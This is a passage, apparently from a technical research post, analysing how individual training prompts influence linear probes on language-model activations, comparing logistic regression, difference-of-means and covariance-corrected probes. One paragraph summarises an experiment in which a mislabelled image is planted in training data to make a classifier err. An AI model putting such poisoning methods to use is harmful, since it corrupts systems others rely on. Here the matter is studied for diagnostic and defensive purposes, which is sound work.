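where g measures how easily the prompt's own push moves its own score. Since g involves the activation twice, it grows with the square of the norm, while z₋ grows only in proportion. Take z₋ = −r and g = 0.05r² for a prompt of norm r. Norm times residual is 0.7 at r = 1 and 9.9 at r = 10, almost proportional, and leverage at r = 10 is still only 0.03. At r = 20 the product is 17.9, and at r = 40 and r = 100 it is about 20. By then the prompt has turned the probe far enough to bring its own score up to the boundary or past it, and no further push is needed.

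Increasing an activation's length at right angles to the original direction first raises the product, then lowers it. With z₋ fixed at 1 and the same g, the product is 0.27 at r = 1, about 1.5 at r = 10 to 20, and 0.8 at r = 100. A slight turn of the probe changes the score of a very long activation a lot, so the fit can classify it confidently without turning far.

Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, uses the same relation between z and z₋ to work out how deletion effects are distributed across a training set when the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions. With two examples per dimension, most examples have low or moderate effects, and the frequency of larger effects drops off quickly. On average, the effect falls with distance from the decision boundary, which agrees with the correct-prompt column. These results have limited bearing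 on odd prompts, because the labels contain no errors and the activations are drawn from a standard Gaussian. In 4,000 dimensions, such draws have nearly identical norms (they vary by about 1 per cent), so the dataset contains no high-norm prompts.

### When dimensions rival or exceed prompts

The first-order influence estimate is the one-step formula without the division by 1 − h:

−S⁻¹(y − p)(x − x̄_w).

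It points in the same direction as the one-step estimate and is shorter. Reducing a prompt's weight from 1 to 1 − t, instead of deleting it, changes the one-step estimate to

−S⁻¹(y − p)(x − x̄_w) · t/(1 − th).

Near t = 0 this is almost a straight line in t, and influence extends that line to t = 1. For a prompt with leverage 0.95, the true curve stays low and then rises steeply just before the prompt is fully removed, as it did for data point A in Cook's linear-regression example.

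With many more prompts than dimensions this hardly matters, because the average leverage is small. With more dimensions than prompts, an activation usually has some part that no combination of the other activations can reproduce. Call its length ℓ. In that direction only the penalty and the prompt itself supply any curvature, so the prompt's leverage is at least

(cℓ²/λ)/(1 + cℓ²/λ).

For c = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, this is 0.09 if λ = 1 and 0.91 if λ = 0.01. When λ = 0.01, the first-order estimate recovers at most 9 per cent of the one-step change.

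Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, proved that in high dimensions the first-order estimate of how removing a training example changes the loss on a new example is about 1 − h times the true change, where h is the removed example's leverage. They then simulated penalised logistic regression with half as many examples as dimensions and compared the estimates with actual refits. At λ = 0.01 the leverages they report average about 0.69, so a typical first-order estimate is less than a third of the true change. The first-order ranking of the training examples had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking, so it put about 6 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. The one-step ranking had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00. At λ = 10 average leverage was below 0.05 and both methods ranked the examples perfectly.

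The table below shows whether the same thing happens with real data, using results from *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025). Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted logistic regressions to features from frozen networks and, for Enron, to word counts, mostly with a light penalty. The last column is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, which gives a rough upper limit on average leverage (leverage can't exceed 1).

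| Dataset | Task | Dimensions | Training examples | Average leverage at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | natural or artificial sound | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | car or truck | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| DogFish | dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1 |
| Enron | spam or ordinary e-mail | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

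On the first five datasets, they removed groups of between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training set, some random and some made up of similar or influential examples, and refitted each time. They compared the changes in test predictions and losses with the summed first-order influences and the summed one-step effects (their "rescaled influence"). The first-order sum typically underestimated the changes, while the one-step sum was close to them in nearly every case, with some visible error on ESC-50. On CatDog, the first-order estimates also ranked the groups in the wrong order. Multiplying them all by a common factor would not have corrected the ranking, because leverage differed between the groups.

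An attacker who wants the classifier to get a particular test image wrong can add that image to the training set with the opposite label. Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested this with AutoTruck, for instance labelling a car as a truck, and estimated how much removing the planted image would change its own score. First-order influence tended to underestimate the change, and the one-step estimate was much closer. Because the probe partly fits the planted image, the image's residual is smaller than it would be under a probe trained without it. The one-step estimate divides by 1 − h, which mostly corrects for this. They don't regard the method as a secure general defence against poisoned data, and a more careful attacker could presumably do better.

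As expected, the first-order and one-step estimates agreed on DogFish when the penalty λ was strong and diverged as it weakened, though the one-step estimate stayed accurate throughout. On random subsets of IMDB, they also agreed when examples far outnumbered dimensions. As the subsets shrank, the first-order estimate became less accurate, and in the smallest ones the one-step sum was no longer perfect either. Language-model probes with thousands of dimensions and hundreds or thousands of prompts are more like DogFish or Enron than the full IMDB set, so I expect the first-order estimate to be unreliable for them unless the penalty is strong.

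*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) gives error rates for logistic regression on standard Gaussian features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, when one random example is removed, the one-step estimate has an error of about d/n² and the first-order estimate has an error of about d^{3/2}/n². The deletion effect itself is of order √d/n in this setting, so the relative error is about √d/n for the one-step estimate and d/n, which is again the average leverage, for the first-order estimate. With d = 100 and n = 100,000, the relative error is roughly 0.01 per cent for the one-step estimate and 0.1 per cent for the first-order estimate.

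Older guarantees were too loose to show this difference. They needed a minimum curvature at every θ, but the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as θ gets longer, so only the penalty could provide that minimum. Their bounds grew like 1/λ³ and were almost uninformative at the small values of λ that people use. The 2026 proof needs enough curvature only near the one-step estimate.

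Even so, the Gaussian rates have been proved only for d much smaller than √n. For activations with 4,096 entries, that would take far more than 17 million prompts. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect an abrupt change outside this range, but they haven't ruled one out. The Gaussian assumption again excludes activations of unusual norm.

For larger random groups, they add a second correction, multiplying the summed one-step effects by n/(n − k) when k of the n examples are removed. This is nearly the same as (n − 1)/(n − k), the factor that makes the sum exact for a class mean. Both factors are needed because fewer examples remain to constrain the fit.

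### Separable data

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that the training data were separable for all 148 visual concepts they tested, such as buildings and dogs. They trained each probe on activations from ResNet50, an image-recognition network, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. The probes made no errors on the training images and averaged 81 per cent accuracy on new ones. The data were separable because the activations had many dimensions relative to the number of examples, and this ratio is often just as high for language-model probes.

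Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no penalty. The loss then has no minimum on separable data, so they look only at each probe's direction. But the direction still depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin direction, while Adam, which adapts its step sizes, gave noticeably different solutions. A deletion effect measured this way could partly reflect where the optimiser stopped, a problem that any positive λ removes.

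As λ approaches zero, the probe approaches the maximum-margin direction, and only the prompts on the margin (those closest to the boundary) still affect it. The residual of a correct and confident prompt is close to exp(−z), so a prompt whose score is 5 higher than that of the margin prompts gets about 150 times less weight in θ. Reducing λ makes θ longer, which widens the gaps between scores and shrinks the relative weight of every prompt off the margin. In the limit, removing one of these prompts has no effect on the direction, however long its activation is.

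Removing a prompt on the margin may or may not turn the probe. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true statements were at (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8) and the false ones at (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8). Suppose there is one prompt at each point and the model has a constant term. All four prompts lie on the margin, and the maximum-margin direction is (0.8, −0.6). Removing (1.6, 0.8) leaves that direction unchanged because the other three prompts still determine it. Removing (0.4, −0.8), a vector half as long, turns the direction by 37 degrees to (1, 0).

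In high dimensions a large part of the dataset can lie on the margin. If the activations are all at right angles to one another and there is no constant term, every prompt does. The maximum-margin probe, scaled so that each prompt scores exactly 1 in favour of its label, is then

θ = Σᵢ ỹᵢxᵢ/‖xᵢ‖²,

with ỹ = 1 for positive prompts and −1 for negative ones. Each prompt contributes a vector of length 1/‖x‖, so a *longer* activation has a smaller effect. With 100 such prompts of norm 1, removing one turns the probe by 5.7 degrees. If one of them has norm 5, removing it turns the probe by only 1.2 degrees. Its label makes no difference to this, since the probe fits a wrong label as easily as a right one.

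The one-step estimate is also most likely to be inaccurate when the classes are nearly separable and λ is very small. Far from the boundary, a prompt's weight p(1 − p) changes exponentially with its score. If removing one prompt shifts another's score by 3, that other prompt's weight can change by a factor of about 20, but the Newton step treats it as constant. The DogFish results suggest that the estimate can still work when there are more dimensions than examples. For the few prompts it ranks highest, refitting the probe without each one takes little compute and gives the actual effect.

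## When do the two kinds of influence agree?

With a very strong penalty, the logistic-regression probe points the same way as the difference of means, and removing any prompt turns both probes by the same angle. This follows from the balance of forces in the logistic fit,

λθ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ.

As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the activations stop affecting the probabilities. Only the constant term is left. It gives every prompt the same probability, π = n₊/n, which is the share of positive prompts in the data. Every positive prompt then has a residual of 1 − π and every negative prompt a residual of −π, so

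λθ → n₊(1 − π)μ₊ − n₋πμ₋ = nπ(1 − π)δ.

This holds even if the classes differ in size. If the model has no constant term, the limit is still a multiple of δ when the classes are the same size or when the overall mean has been subtracted from the data.

The deletion effects can be compared in the same limit. All the weights p(1 − p) become equal, so the weighted mean x̄_w becomes the ordinary mean of all the activations, x̄. The matrix S becomes λI, and each prompt's leverage becomes 1/n. For a positive prompt, the one-step estimate turns into

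Δθ → −(1 − π)(x − x̄) · n/((n − 1)λ),

which in this limit is also the exact deletion effect. The difference of means has x − μ₊ where this formula has x − x̄, but the two deviations are closely related:

x − x̄ = (x − μ₊) + (1 − π)δ.

The extra term is a multiple of δ, so it changes the probe's length but not its direction. With 100 prompts in each class, removing a positive prompt that lies exactly on its class mean leaves δ unchanged and shortens θ by 0.5 per cent without changing its direction.

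### How strong is strong enough?

S is close to λI only if λ is much larger than the curvature from the data. In each direction, that curvature is at most n/4 times the variance of the activations. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 standardised coordinates, the data have curvature in at most 999 directions, and at p = 1/2 it averages about 1,000 across them. λ would have to be far above 1,000 for S to be close to λI, so the value of 10 that Bajwa and Poesio use would be much too small on such a dataset.

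Standardising also changes the limit. The strongly penalised probe becomes the difference of means in the standardised coordinates. In the original coordinates, this is δ with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance. Carmichael and Marron (2017) point out in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* that, in general, rescaling the data and then fitting a simple classifier amounts to fitting a different classifier to the original data. For example, naive Bayes is a difference of means after this kind of rescaling.

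Their main results concern the support vector machine, which is fitted to leave a wide gap between the classes, with a weight C on violations of that gap. A small C corresponds to a strong penalty. When the classes are the same size and C is below a certain threshold, the support vector machine's direction is exactly δ, whereas logistic regression only approaches δ. The threshold depends on the diameter of the training data, so one very distant activation can change how strong the penalty has to be.

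Carmichael and Marron also give an example in which adding a single point makes the classifier useless but barely changes its direction. They drew 20 points per class in two dimensions, then added one more to the positive class. With a small C, the support vector machine's direction was still close to δ, but the constant term had moved the boundary past the smaller class, so every point was assigned to the larger class.

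Strongly penalised logistic regression has the same weakness. With 100 prompts in each class, removing a positive prompt lowers every log-odds score by about 0.01. The average positive prompt scores only 25‖δ‖²/λ above the boundary, so if λ is more than about 2,500‖δ‖², even that prompt's predicted probability falls below one half. The ranking of prompts hardly changes, so someone who uses a very strong penalty should set the threshold separately.

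### Equal residuals without a strong penalty

The argument for the direction used a large λ only to make the residuals equal within each class. Whenever they are equal within each class and the model has a constant term, θ is a multiple of δ, whatever the penalty.

The two kinds of influence agree, for example, when the two classes are equally large and all activations have the same norm and lie at right angles to one another. By symmetry, every prompt then has the same residual, up to sign. With 100 prompts, removing one rotates the maximum-margin probe by 5.7 degrees and the difference of means by 5.8 degrees. Data with many more dimensions than prompts can come close to this arrangement, but a few activations with unusual norms are enough to break it.

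The residuals of a probe trained on real activations can be far from equal. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for sex to activations from an image model trained to recognise individual gorillas. They split the logistic-regression probe into contributions from its training images. By the balance of forces, each image contributes its activation times its residual, divided by λ. Blackbacks, maturing males that can look like adult females, were four times as common among the images with the largest contributions as in the training set. Most of them lay near the decision boundary, where residuals are large.

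A difference of means gives every image of a male the same weight. It also did worse on gorillas that were not in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.91 for logistic regression. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) Removing all the images of any one gorilla and refitting changed the AUROC by at most 0.016, even for the gorillas that contributed most, and removing some of those top contributors improved it.

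### The covariance-corrected probe

The covariance-corrected mass-mean probe is β = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how widely activations spread around their own class means. Like the difference-of-means probe δ, it has a closed formula, but a prompt's influence on it depends on the prompt's score, as in logistic regression.

Prendergast and Smith define the influence function by replacing a small share ε of the data with copies of one point and measuring how fast the estimate begins to change. For a positive prompt, write d = x − μ₊ for its deviation. The positive mean, and with it δ, changes at the rate d/π. The covariance matrix changes at the rate ddᵀ − Σ. The product rule then gives the influence on β:

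Σ⁻¹d/π − Σ⁻¹(ddᵀ − Σ)Σ⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹d [1/π − dᵀβ] + β.

Dividing by −n turns this into an estimate of the deletion effect. For a negative prompt, with d = x − μ₋, the influence is

−Σ⁻¹d [1/(1 − π) + dᵀβ] + β.

The final β changes only the probe's length. In the bracket, dᵀβ is how far the prompt's score is above its class average. For a positive prompt with an average score, the bracket is 1/π, the same factor as for the difference of means. The bracket grows as the score falls. It is zero when the score is 1/π above the class average and negative for higher scores, so a prompt classified correctly with extreme confidence also influences the probe.

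Linear regression on the 0/1 labels explains this behaviour. It gives the same direction as β, and its residual is proportional to the bracket. Unlike the logistic function, a straight line can overshoot a label of 1, so a prompt far on the correct side can pull the fit back.

A positive prompt has no first-order influence on the direction of β in two cases:

- It lies on the line through the two class means. Then d is a multiple of δ, so Σ⁻¹d is a multiple of β and only the length changes.
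- It scores exactly 1/π above its class average, however far it lies to the side.

Prendergast and Smith also call an outlier harmless if its offset from the overall mean is at right angles to the discriminant direction, but their Theorem 2 does not support this. For two classes, the theorem's measure of harm is proportional to the squared product of the bracket above and the prompt's covariance-adjusted distance from the line through the class means. Such an outlier has the same score as the overall mean, which is (1 − π)δᵀβ below the outlier's class average. Its bracket is therefore 1/π + (1 − π)δᵀβ. This is larger than the bracket of an average prompt, and the outlier's influence grows without limit as it moves further out.

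Because the measure is a product, distance alone is a poor guide to influence. Prendergast and Smith's example uses chemical measurements of wines from three grape varieties. The wine furthest from the overall mean, after adjusting for covariance, was also the most influential. But the second furthest had little influence, and the second most influential was only fifteenth in distance.

### Three multipliers

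For all three probes, a prompt's influence is a number times a deviation. The table gives both for a positive prompt but omits the final β in the corrected probe's formula.

| Probe | Multiplier | Deviation | Behaviour of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, δ | 1/π | x − μ₊ | the same for every prompt in the class |
| Covariance-corrected, β | 1/π − (x − μ₊)ᵀβ | Σ⁻¹(x − μ₊) | linear in the score, without limit |
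| Logistic regression, θ | 1 − p | nS⁻¹(x − x̄_w) | between 0 and 1 |

Two probes can have the same direction but different multipliers. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ and the data are unlimited. If Σ is also the identity, then Σ⁻¹δ = δ and all three probes have the same direction.

Suppose the class means in such a dataset are 2 units apart, the classes are equally large, the penalty is negligible, and there are many more prompts than dimensions. The next table shows how strongly a positive prompt's sideways deviation affects each probe, after rescaling θ to the length of δ. The score is the prompt's log-odds of being positive.

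| Score | Difference of means | Covariance-corrected | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 10 | 8.9 |
| −2 | 2 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 2 (class average) | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 2 | −4 | 0.003 |

Of the three probes, the difference of means turns least when a prompt is misclassified, while logistic regression turns least when a prompt is confidently correct. The root-mean-square multiplier over all prompts is 2 for the difference of means, 2.8 for the corrected probe and 3.0 for logistic regression. An ordinary dataset of this kind therefore disturbs the difference of means least, though this advantage depends on the activations spreading equally in every direction.

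The shape of the loss limits the logistic multiplier, and some penalties remove that limit. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) studies penalties on the scores instead of the weights. For Gaussian data, penalties on the scores drive logistic regression towards Fisher's discriminant, whereas a penalty on the weights would drive it towards δ. Score penalties also drive it towards Fisher's discriminant for any data if each example's loss is quadratic, of the form a(z − z*)² for a target score z*. The slope of a quadratic loss is linear in the score, so its multiplier has no upper limit.

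### Why a huge outlier cannot drag the corrected probe

The influence function of β grows with the square of an outlier's distance, but the effect of deleting the outlier stays bounded. The growth is quadratic because the bracket and the deviation each grow in proportion to the distance. The influence function describes adding a tiny share of the outlier to clean data, too little to change Σ much. A whole outlier inflates Σ along its own axis, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then shrinks everything along that axis.

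Let δ₀ be the difference of means without the outlier and A the covariance matrix without it. Place the outlier at a distance r from the mean of the rest of its class, in the direction of a unit vector u. Including it adds ru/n₊ to δ₀ and roughly r²uuᵀ/n to A. The outlier's contribution to the difference of means grows like r, but the inverse covariance along u shrinks like 1/r², so their product fades like 1/r. As r grows,

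β → A⁻¹δ₀ − A⁻¹u · (uᵀA⁻¹δ₀)/(uᵀA⁻¹u).

The second term does not contain r. It removes exactly enough from the probe to make uᵀβ zero, so the probe stops using the outlier's axis, u. The difference of means instead turns ever closer to u.

A bounded effect can still be large. If the clean probe pointed mostly along u, little of it remains, and the remainder may point in a quite different direction. In thousands of dimensions, a random axis is nearly perpendicular to the probe, so removing that axis would usually have little effect.

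### Quiet directions

Dividing by the covariance helps against large outliers but makes the probe sensitive to small deviations along directions in which the activations barely vary. If the standard deviation along a principal direction is σ, a deviation of size a along it becomes a/σ². A typical deviation, with a = σ, becomes 1/σ, so a typical prompt moves the probe more along directions with smaller σ.

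Adding a constant κ to every variance limits this. The corrected probe becomes (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ, and a deviation of one standard deviation becomes σ/(σ² + κ), which is largest when the variance σ² equals κ. The table shows this value for three directions, with the last column multiplied by κ for readability.

| Standard deviation σ | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ very large (times κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
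| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without κ, single prompts move the probe mostly along low-variance directions. With a very large κ, the probe is the difference of means again, and single prompts move it mostly along high-variance directions.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied the same trade-off in probes fitted by linear regression, with and without a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared weights). Along each principal direction, the weight is

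(covariance with the target)/(σ² + λ/n).

Even a direction unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically proportional to σ/√n. Without a penalty, the probe's weight is this covariance divided by σ², which is of order 1/(σ√n) and grows without bound as σ shrinks. As λ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances. With 0/1 labels, the covariances are proportional to δ, and for any λ the ridge probe has the same direction as (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ, where κ = λ/n.

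In their main experiment, Emneby and colleagues predicted the birth years of 8,000 named people from Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match.

| Direction | Variance along it | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, no penalty | 0.02 | 13.7 |
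| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Trained directly on swaps | 8.3 | 6.4 |

The unpenalised direction had practically no effect on the model, since the error is also 13.7 without any swap. The angle to the direction trained on swaps was 26 degrees for the ridge direction and 85 degrees for the unpenalised one. The chosen λ corresponds to κ = 1.25, which mainly suppresses directions with variances below about 1. Much larger penalties made the ridge direction worse again.

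They did not measure the influence of single prompts, but one of their checks gives indirect evidence of it. On an 80/20 split, the unpenalised probe's squared error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on new data, a factor of 7.6. In least squares, leaving a prompt out divides its residual by 1 − h, where h is the prompt's leverage. With 4,096 dimensions and 6,400 training prompts, the average leverage is 0.64, which would raise the squared error by a factor of about 1/0.36², or 7.7. So the gap is about what one would expect from each prompt's influence on its own prediction. With the ridge penalty, the error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

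However, a probe can predict new data well without its direction being useful for interventions. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out examples better than the ridge probe, but interventions along its direction had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues also point out that their theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes used in practice are logistic.

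Another way to control low-variance directions is to discard them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the 200 highest-variance principal components of 2,304-dimensional activations before applying the covariance correction. It uses the corrected probe only to measure accuracy and takes plain δ as the concept's direction, so one kind of influence applies to its accuracy results and the other to its concept directions.

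### Between the discriminant and the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ for detection and steering. They used 13 values of κ, with δ itself as the end point, for three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and two concepts, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews.

They express κ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is hundreds of thousands of times larger in Gemma than in LLaMA. In LLaMA, κ = 1 is about 100τ and gives a direction close to the difference of means. In Gemma, κ = 1 is a tiny fraction of τ and gives a direction close to the discriminant. Using κ = 1 for both models would therefore mean comparing two different kinds of probe, with different sensitivities to single prompts.

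Detection was best near κ = τ in all six combinations, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. Steering worked best with κ between 10τ and 316τ. Directions near κ = τ had a cosine similarity with δ of only 0.25 to 0.46, an angle of 63 to 76 degrees. The simple deletion formula for δ should therefore be a reasonable guide for many steering vectors, but it could be badly wrong for a probe tuned for detection.

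The advantage of a moderate κ over δ depends on how unevenly the activations spread. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for ridge-penalised classifiers in high dimensions. If the variance is spread evenly over the dimensions, the error falls steadily as the penalty grows, and averaging is best. If one direction has much larger variance than the rest, averaging is no longer optimal, and using no penalty can be best.

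Sadeghi and Becker stress that their results concern this closed-form family, and that a trained logistic-regression probe may behave differently. With a strong penalty, though, the two are closely related. When scores are small, the fitted probability is nearly linear in them:

pᵢ ≈ π + π(1 − π)θᵀ(xᵢ − x̄).

Putting this into the balance of forces gives a θ that points along (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ, with

κ = λ/(nπ(1 − π)).

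For two equally large classes, κ is 4λ/n. With 1,000 prompts, κ = τ corresponds to a λ of about 2.5 in LLaMA and between 1 and 1.75 million in Gemma. These figures are rough because a probe that separates the classes well has scores too large for the linear approximation. But they differ so much that copying λ from one model to another can change how much single prompts matter, unless the activations have been standardised first. Doubling the dataset while keeping λ fixed also changes this, because it halves κ and moves the probe away from δ.

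The small-κ end behaves differently when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, as in Sadeghi and Becker's data, because Σ then has no inverse. As κ approaches zero, the probe approaches the part of δ perpendicular to every within-class deviation, so all training prompts in a class get the same score. Moving one prompt along the line that joins it to the mean of the rest of its class doesn't change this limiting probe, because the deviations still span the same directions and δ changes only within them. Removing the prompt therefore has the same effect in this limit whether it lies one unit or a thousand units from that mean.

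## Which probe is more sensitive to a high-norm prompt?

The difference-of-means probe is usually more sensitive to a high-norm prompt, because logistic regression can often classify a very long activation correctly by turning its direction only slightly. If the activation is on the wrong side of the boundary and a slight turn cannot correct that, logistic regression is more sensitive, at least until the norm becomes extreme.

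General advice conflicts. Pregibon warned that extreme points distort logistic regression fits, while a George Mason University course page, *Comparison of Linear Methods for Classification*, calls logistic regression "more resistant to extreme values" than Fisher's linear discriminant. A very small dataset shows when each claim holds.

In this example, 50 positive prompts are at (1, 0) and 50 negative prompts are at (−1, 0), and then one positive prompt is moved. Without the moved prompt, both probes point along the horizontal axis, so the angle between a probe and that axis shows how much the moved prompt turns the probe.

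The logistic regression has no constant term, though adding one would change the figures below only slightly. Without a constant, a negative prompt at (−1, 0) affects the fit exactly as a positive prompt at (1, 0) does. The 99 unmoved prompts therefore all have the same score in favour of their own label, and their residuals all have the same size, q₀. The moved prompt's residual has size q.

### Right side, off the axis

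If the moved prompt is at (1, r), it keeps its horizontal position and gains length at right angles to the probe. The difference of means becomes (2, r/50), so it tilts upwards with a slope of r/100.

For logistic regression, write θ = (a, b). The balance of forces gives

λa = 99q₀ + q and λb = rq,

so the slope is b/a = rq/(99q₀ + q). If the moved prompt had the same residual as the others, this would also be r/100. But any upward tilt gives the moved prompt a higher score than the others, a + rb instead of a, and therefore a smaller residual. Logistic regression tilts less than the difference of means here whatever the penalty. With λ = 1 the figures are:

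| r | Difference of means turns by | Logistic regression turns by | Score of moved prompt | Its residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57° | 0.56° | 3.4 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 5.7° | 1.9° | 4.5 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 45° | 0.75° | 7.7 | 0.0004 |

At r = 1, the two probes turn by almost the same angle. The logistic probe turns most, by about 1.9 degrees, when r is near 9, and longer activations turn it less. At r = 100, a turn of 0.75 degrees raises the prompt's score from 3.4 to 7.7. At that score the residual is so small that the vertical push, rq, is only 0.04, compared with 0.11 at r = 10.

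Linear regression can behave similarly. *Robust Variable Selection and Estimation Via Adaptive Elastic Net S-Estimators* (2021) describes data points with an extreme value in a predictor unrelated to the outcome. The more extreme the value, the smaller the coefficient the regression gives that predictor, because even a small coefficient times a huge value changes the prediction a lot.

A first-order calculation greatly overestimates how far this prompt turns the logistic-regression probe. Suppose we start from the probe fitted to the other 99 prompts, add the prompt at (1, 100) with a tiny weight, and extrapolate linearly to its full weight. The predicted turn is about 45 degrees, the same as for the difference of means, because all the residuals are equal at the starting point. The actual turn is only 0.75 degrees. As the prompt's weight grows, the probe tilts and the prompt's residual falls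 sharply, so the linear extrapolation is no longer accurate.

### Wrong side, but separable

If the moved prompt is now at (−1, r), it sits on the negative side despite its positive label, as a mislabelled or unusual prompt might. A probe can still separate the two classes by tilting upwards.

The difference of means is (1.96, r/50), with a slope of r/98. When λ is close to zero, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin direction, which gives the moved prompt and the other 99 the same score. This requires −a + rb = a, so the slope is 2/r. One slope rises with r and the other falls:

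| r | Difference of means | Logistic regression, λ near 0 | Logistic regression, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° | 63° | 16° |
| 10 | 5.8° | 11° | 10° |
| 14 | 8.1° | 8.1° | 8.1° |
| 100 | 46° | 1.1° | 1.7° |

The prompt that harms the logistic-regression probe most has a norm of only 1.4. Its vertical component is small and adds little to the score, so the probe has to rotate a long way to classify the prompt correctly. The probe has to rotate very little to classify a prompt with a vertical component of 100.

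For every λ, the logistic probe turns more than the difference of means when r is below 14 and less when r is above 14. In both cases, the logistic slope b/a lies between 2/r, the slope of the maximum-margin direction, and r/98, the slope of the difference of means. Changing λ only moves it between these two values. To see why, note that the balance of forces gives b/a = rq/(99q₀ − q), which is less than r/98 exactly when q is less than q₀. That happens exactly when the moved prompt scores higher than the others, which means that b/a is greater than 2/r. At r = 14, the difference of means gives all 100 prompts the same score, so all the residuals are equal and the two probes have the same direction for every λ.

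With n prompts instead of 100, the crossover is at r = √(2(n − 2)), or about 45 for 1,000 prompts. This may overstate how long an activation must be to harm the difference of means more than logistic regression, because the 99 unmoved prompts in this dataset differ only in their class. In a space with thousands of dimensions, each prompt also has a large component that is mostly unrelated to the other prompts.

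To imitate this, give every unmoved prompt an extra component of length s along a private axis, at right angles to everything else, and let r be the length of the moved prompt's private component. The crossover is now at

r² = s² + 2(n − 2).

With n = 100 and s = 5, it occurs at r ≈ 15, about three times the ordinary norm. The next table shows how far each probe turns when the moved prompt is on the wrong side and λ is close to zero.

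| Length of moved prompt's private component | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the same as the others) | 2.6° | 22° |
| 50 | 24° | 2.3° |

Multiplying the prompt's norm by ten almost exactly swaps the two results. If the high-norm prompt is on the correct side, the difference-of-means direction still turns by 24 degrees, while the logistic-regression direction turns by only 0.3 degrees. Which side the prompt is on hardly affects the difference of means but greatly affects logistic regression, especially when the prompt's norm is ordinary.

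### Wrong side, on the axis

A tilt helps only if the prompt has some length off the axis. At (−r, 0) it has none. The probe can't turn to accommodate the prompt, so it can only get shorter. With λ = 1:

| r | Difference of means, length | Logistic regression, weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt not moved | 2 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| 30 | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 |

The difference of means shrinks linearly as r grows. Logistic regression loses 41 per cent of its weight by r = 10 and 98 per cent by r = 50. While the weight is large, the misplaced prompt has a residual of almost 1 and pushes the weight down with a force of almost r. The other 99 prompts push back harder as the weight shrinks and their residuals grow, but those residuals only reach one half near a weight of zero, which limits the combined push to 49.5. Once r exceeds 49.5, the weight can stay positive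 only if it is small enough for the misplaced prompt's residual to fall well below 1. At r = 50, the logistic-regression probe gives an ordinary positive prompt a 0.52 probability of being positive, down from 0.97 before the move.

The usual diagnostics understate this prompt's influence. At r = 10 its leverage is only about 0.00000002, because the probe's predicted probability for it is so close to 0 or 1. *Identification of multiple high leverage points in logistic regression* (Imon and Hadi, 2013) contrasts this with linear regression, where the most extreme points always have the highest leverage. The one-step estimate is closer, but it predicts that removing the prompt would raise the weight by 0.87, and the actual increase is 1.37. The estimate is too low because the Newton step treats the curvature from the other prompts as fixed, when it is about three times as high with this prompt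 in the training set as without it.

Both probes reach zero at r = 99 and point the other way for any larger r. This is no coincidence. At θ = 0 the logistic model gives every prompt a probability of one half, so the loss falls fastest in the direction

½(50μ₊ − 50μ₋) = 25δ.

The objective is convex, so its minimum lies on the downhill side, and δᵀθ is therefore positive unless δ is zero. In one dimension, this means θ and δ have the same sign, so an outlier can't reverse the logistic probe without also reversing the difference of means. In more dimensions, the same argument shows that the two probes, fitted to the same data, are less than 90 degrees apart for any positive λ.

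### From a collapsed weight to a turned probe

With only one feature, shrinking its weight changes the probe's length but not its direction. If other features can also separate the classes, their weights increase to compensate, which changes the probe's direction.

Suppose the positive prompts are at (1, 1) and the negative prompts at (−1, −1), so that two features carry the same information. Both probes then point along the diagonal. Move one positive prompt to (−r, 1), where the first feature is badly wrong and the second is still right. With λ = 1 the probes turn by these angles:

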